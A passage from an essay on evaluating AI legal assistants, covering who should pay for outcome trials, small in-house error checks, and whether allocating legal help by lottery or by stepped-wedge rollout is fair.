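Raman and colleagues answer the objection about cost by arguing that the cost is limited and comes early. Their argument is fair for the early steps but much less so for an outcome trial that takes thousands of hours.

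Large institutions can usually justify the time spent on checking. If 4% of 30,000 judgments a year are wrong, an assistant that halved the rate would prevent about 600 wrongful judgments a year. Even the 3,200-hour design would then take little more than five hours of checking for each one prevented in the first year. A firm with five lawyers would gain far less from the same checking, and it has too few cases to run the trial.

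Such a firm should rely on somebody else's outcome trial and check only whether its own use is similar to the use tested. Suppliers should pay for the trial, because one trial can serve all their customers. At $100 an hour, 3,200 hours of checking costs $320,000, or $640 per firm if 500 firms share it. The supplier should register the trial beforehand, so that it cannot quietly drop a bad result.

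The firm can still run the tool on 60 of its own finished files, which takes 15 hours at 15 minutes a file. If there are no serious errors, the firm can be 95% confident that the true rate of such errors is below about 5%. The test can rule out a bad tool, but passing it would not justify using the tool unsupervised. If no outcome trial exists, the firm can limit the tool to drafts that a lawyer checks in full. The Federal Reserve similarly considers size, and expects its guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

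### Whether a lottery for legal help is fair

Legal aid offices already turn people away, often on a first-come, first-served basis, which favours those who have the time and confidence to ask early. When there is not enough help for everyone, allocating it by lottery is arguably fairer, even though it may seem unfair that some people get help by luck. A lottery also makes it possible to test whether the help works.

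Earlier trials suggest that the effect of offering legal help is hard to guess. In *Randomized Evaluation in Legal Assistance* (2012), Greiner and Pattanayak randomly offered representation by Harvard law students to people in appeals over unemployment benefits. The offer did not detectably improve their chances of winning, and it delayed the decision. In *The Limits of Unbundled Legal Assistance* (2013), Greiner, Pattanayak and Hennessy studied evictions in a Massachusetts court. About two-thirds of tenants offered a lawyer kept their homes, compared with about a third of those offered only limited help. After that result, it would be much harder to justify withholding an available lawyer from a similar tenant for another trial.

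A chatbot's effect on eviction cases is far less certain, so a trial could be fair if the comparison group still gets all the help it would have had without the trial. Anyone with an urgent deadline should go straight to a lawyer instead of being randomly assigned to a group.

A stepped-wedge trial gives every group the tool eventually, but the objection may still apply to the groups that have to wait. Brown and Lilford (2006), in *The stepped wedge trial design*, consider the design particularly relevant when people expect a treatment to do more good than harm. Hargreaves and colleagues disagree in part, arguing that nothing justifies making some groups wait if the main purpose is to measure the effect and there is no real doubt about the benefit. Their argument is stronger in law than in many other fields, because a tenant evicted in March gains nothing when her court adopts the tool in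 September. But if the courts could not all have adopted the tool in March anyway, drawing lots for the order treats her no worse than any other timetable would.
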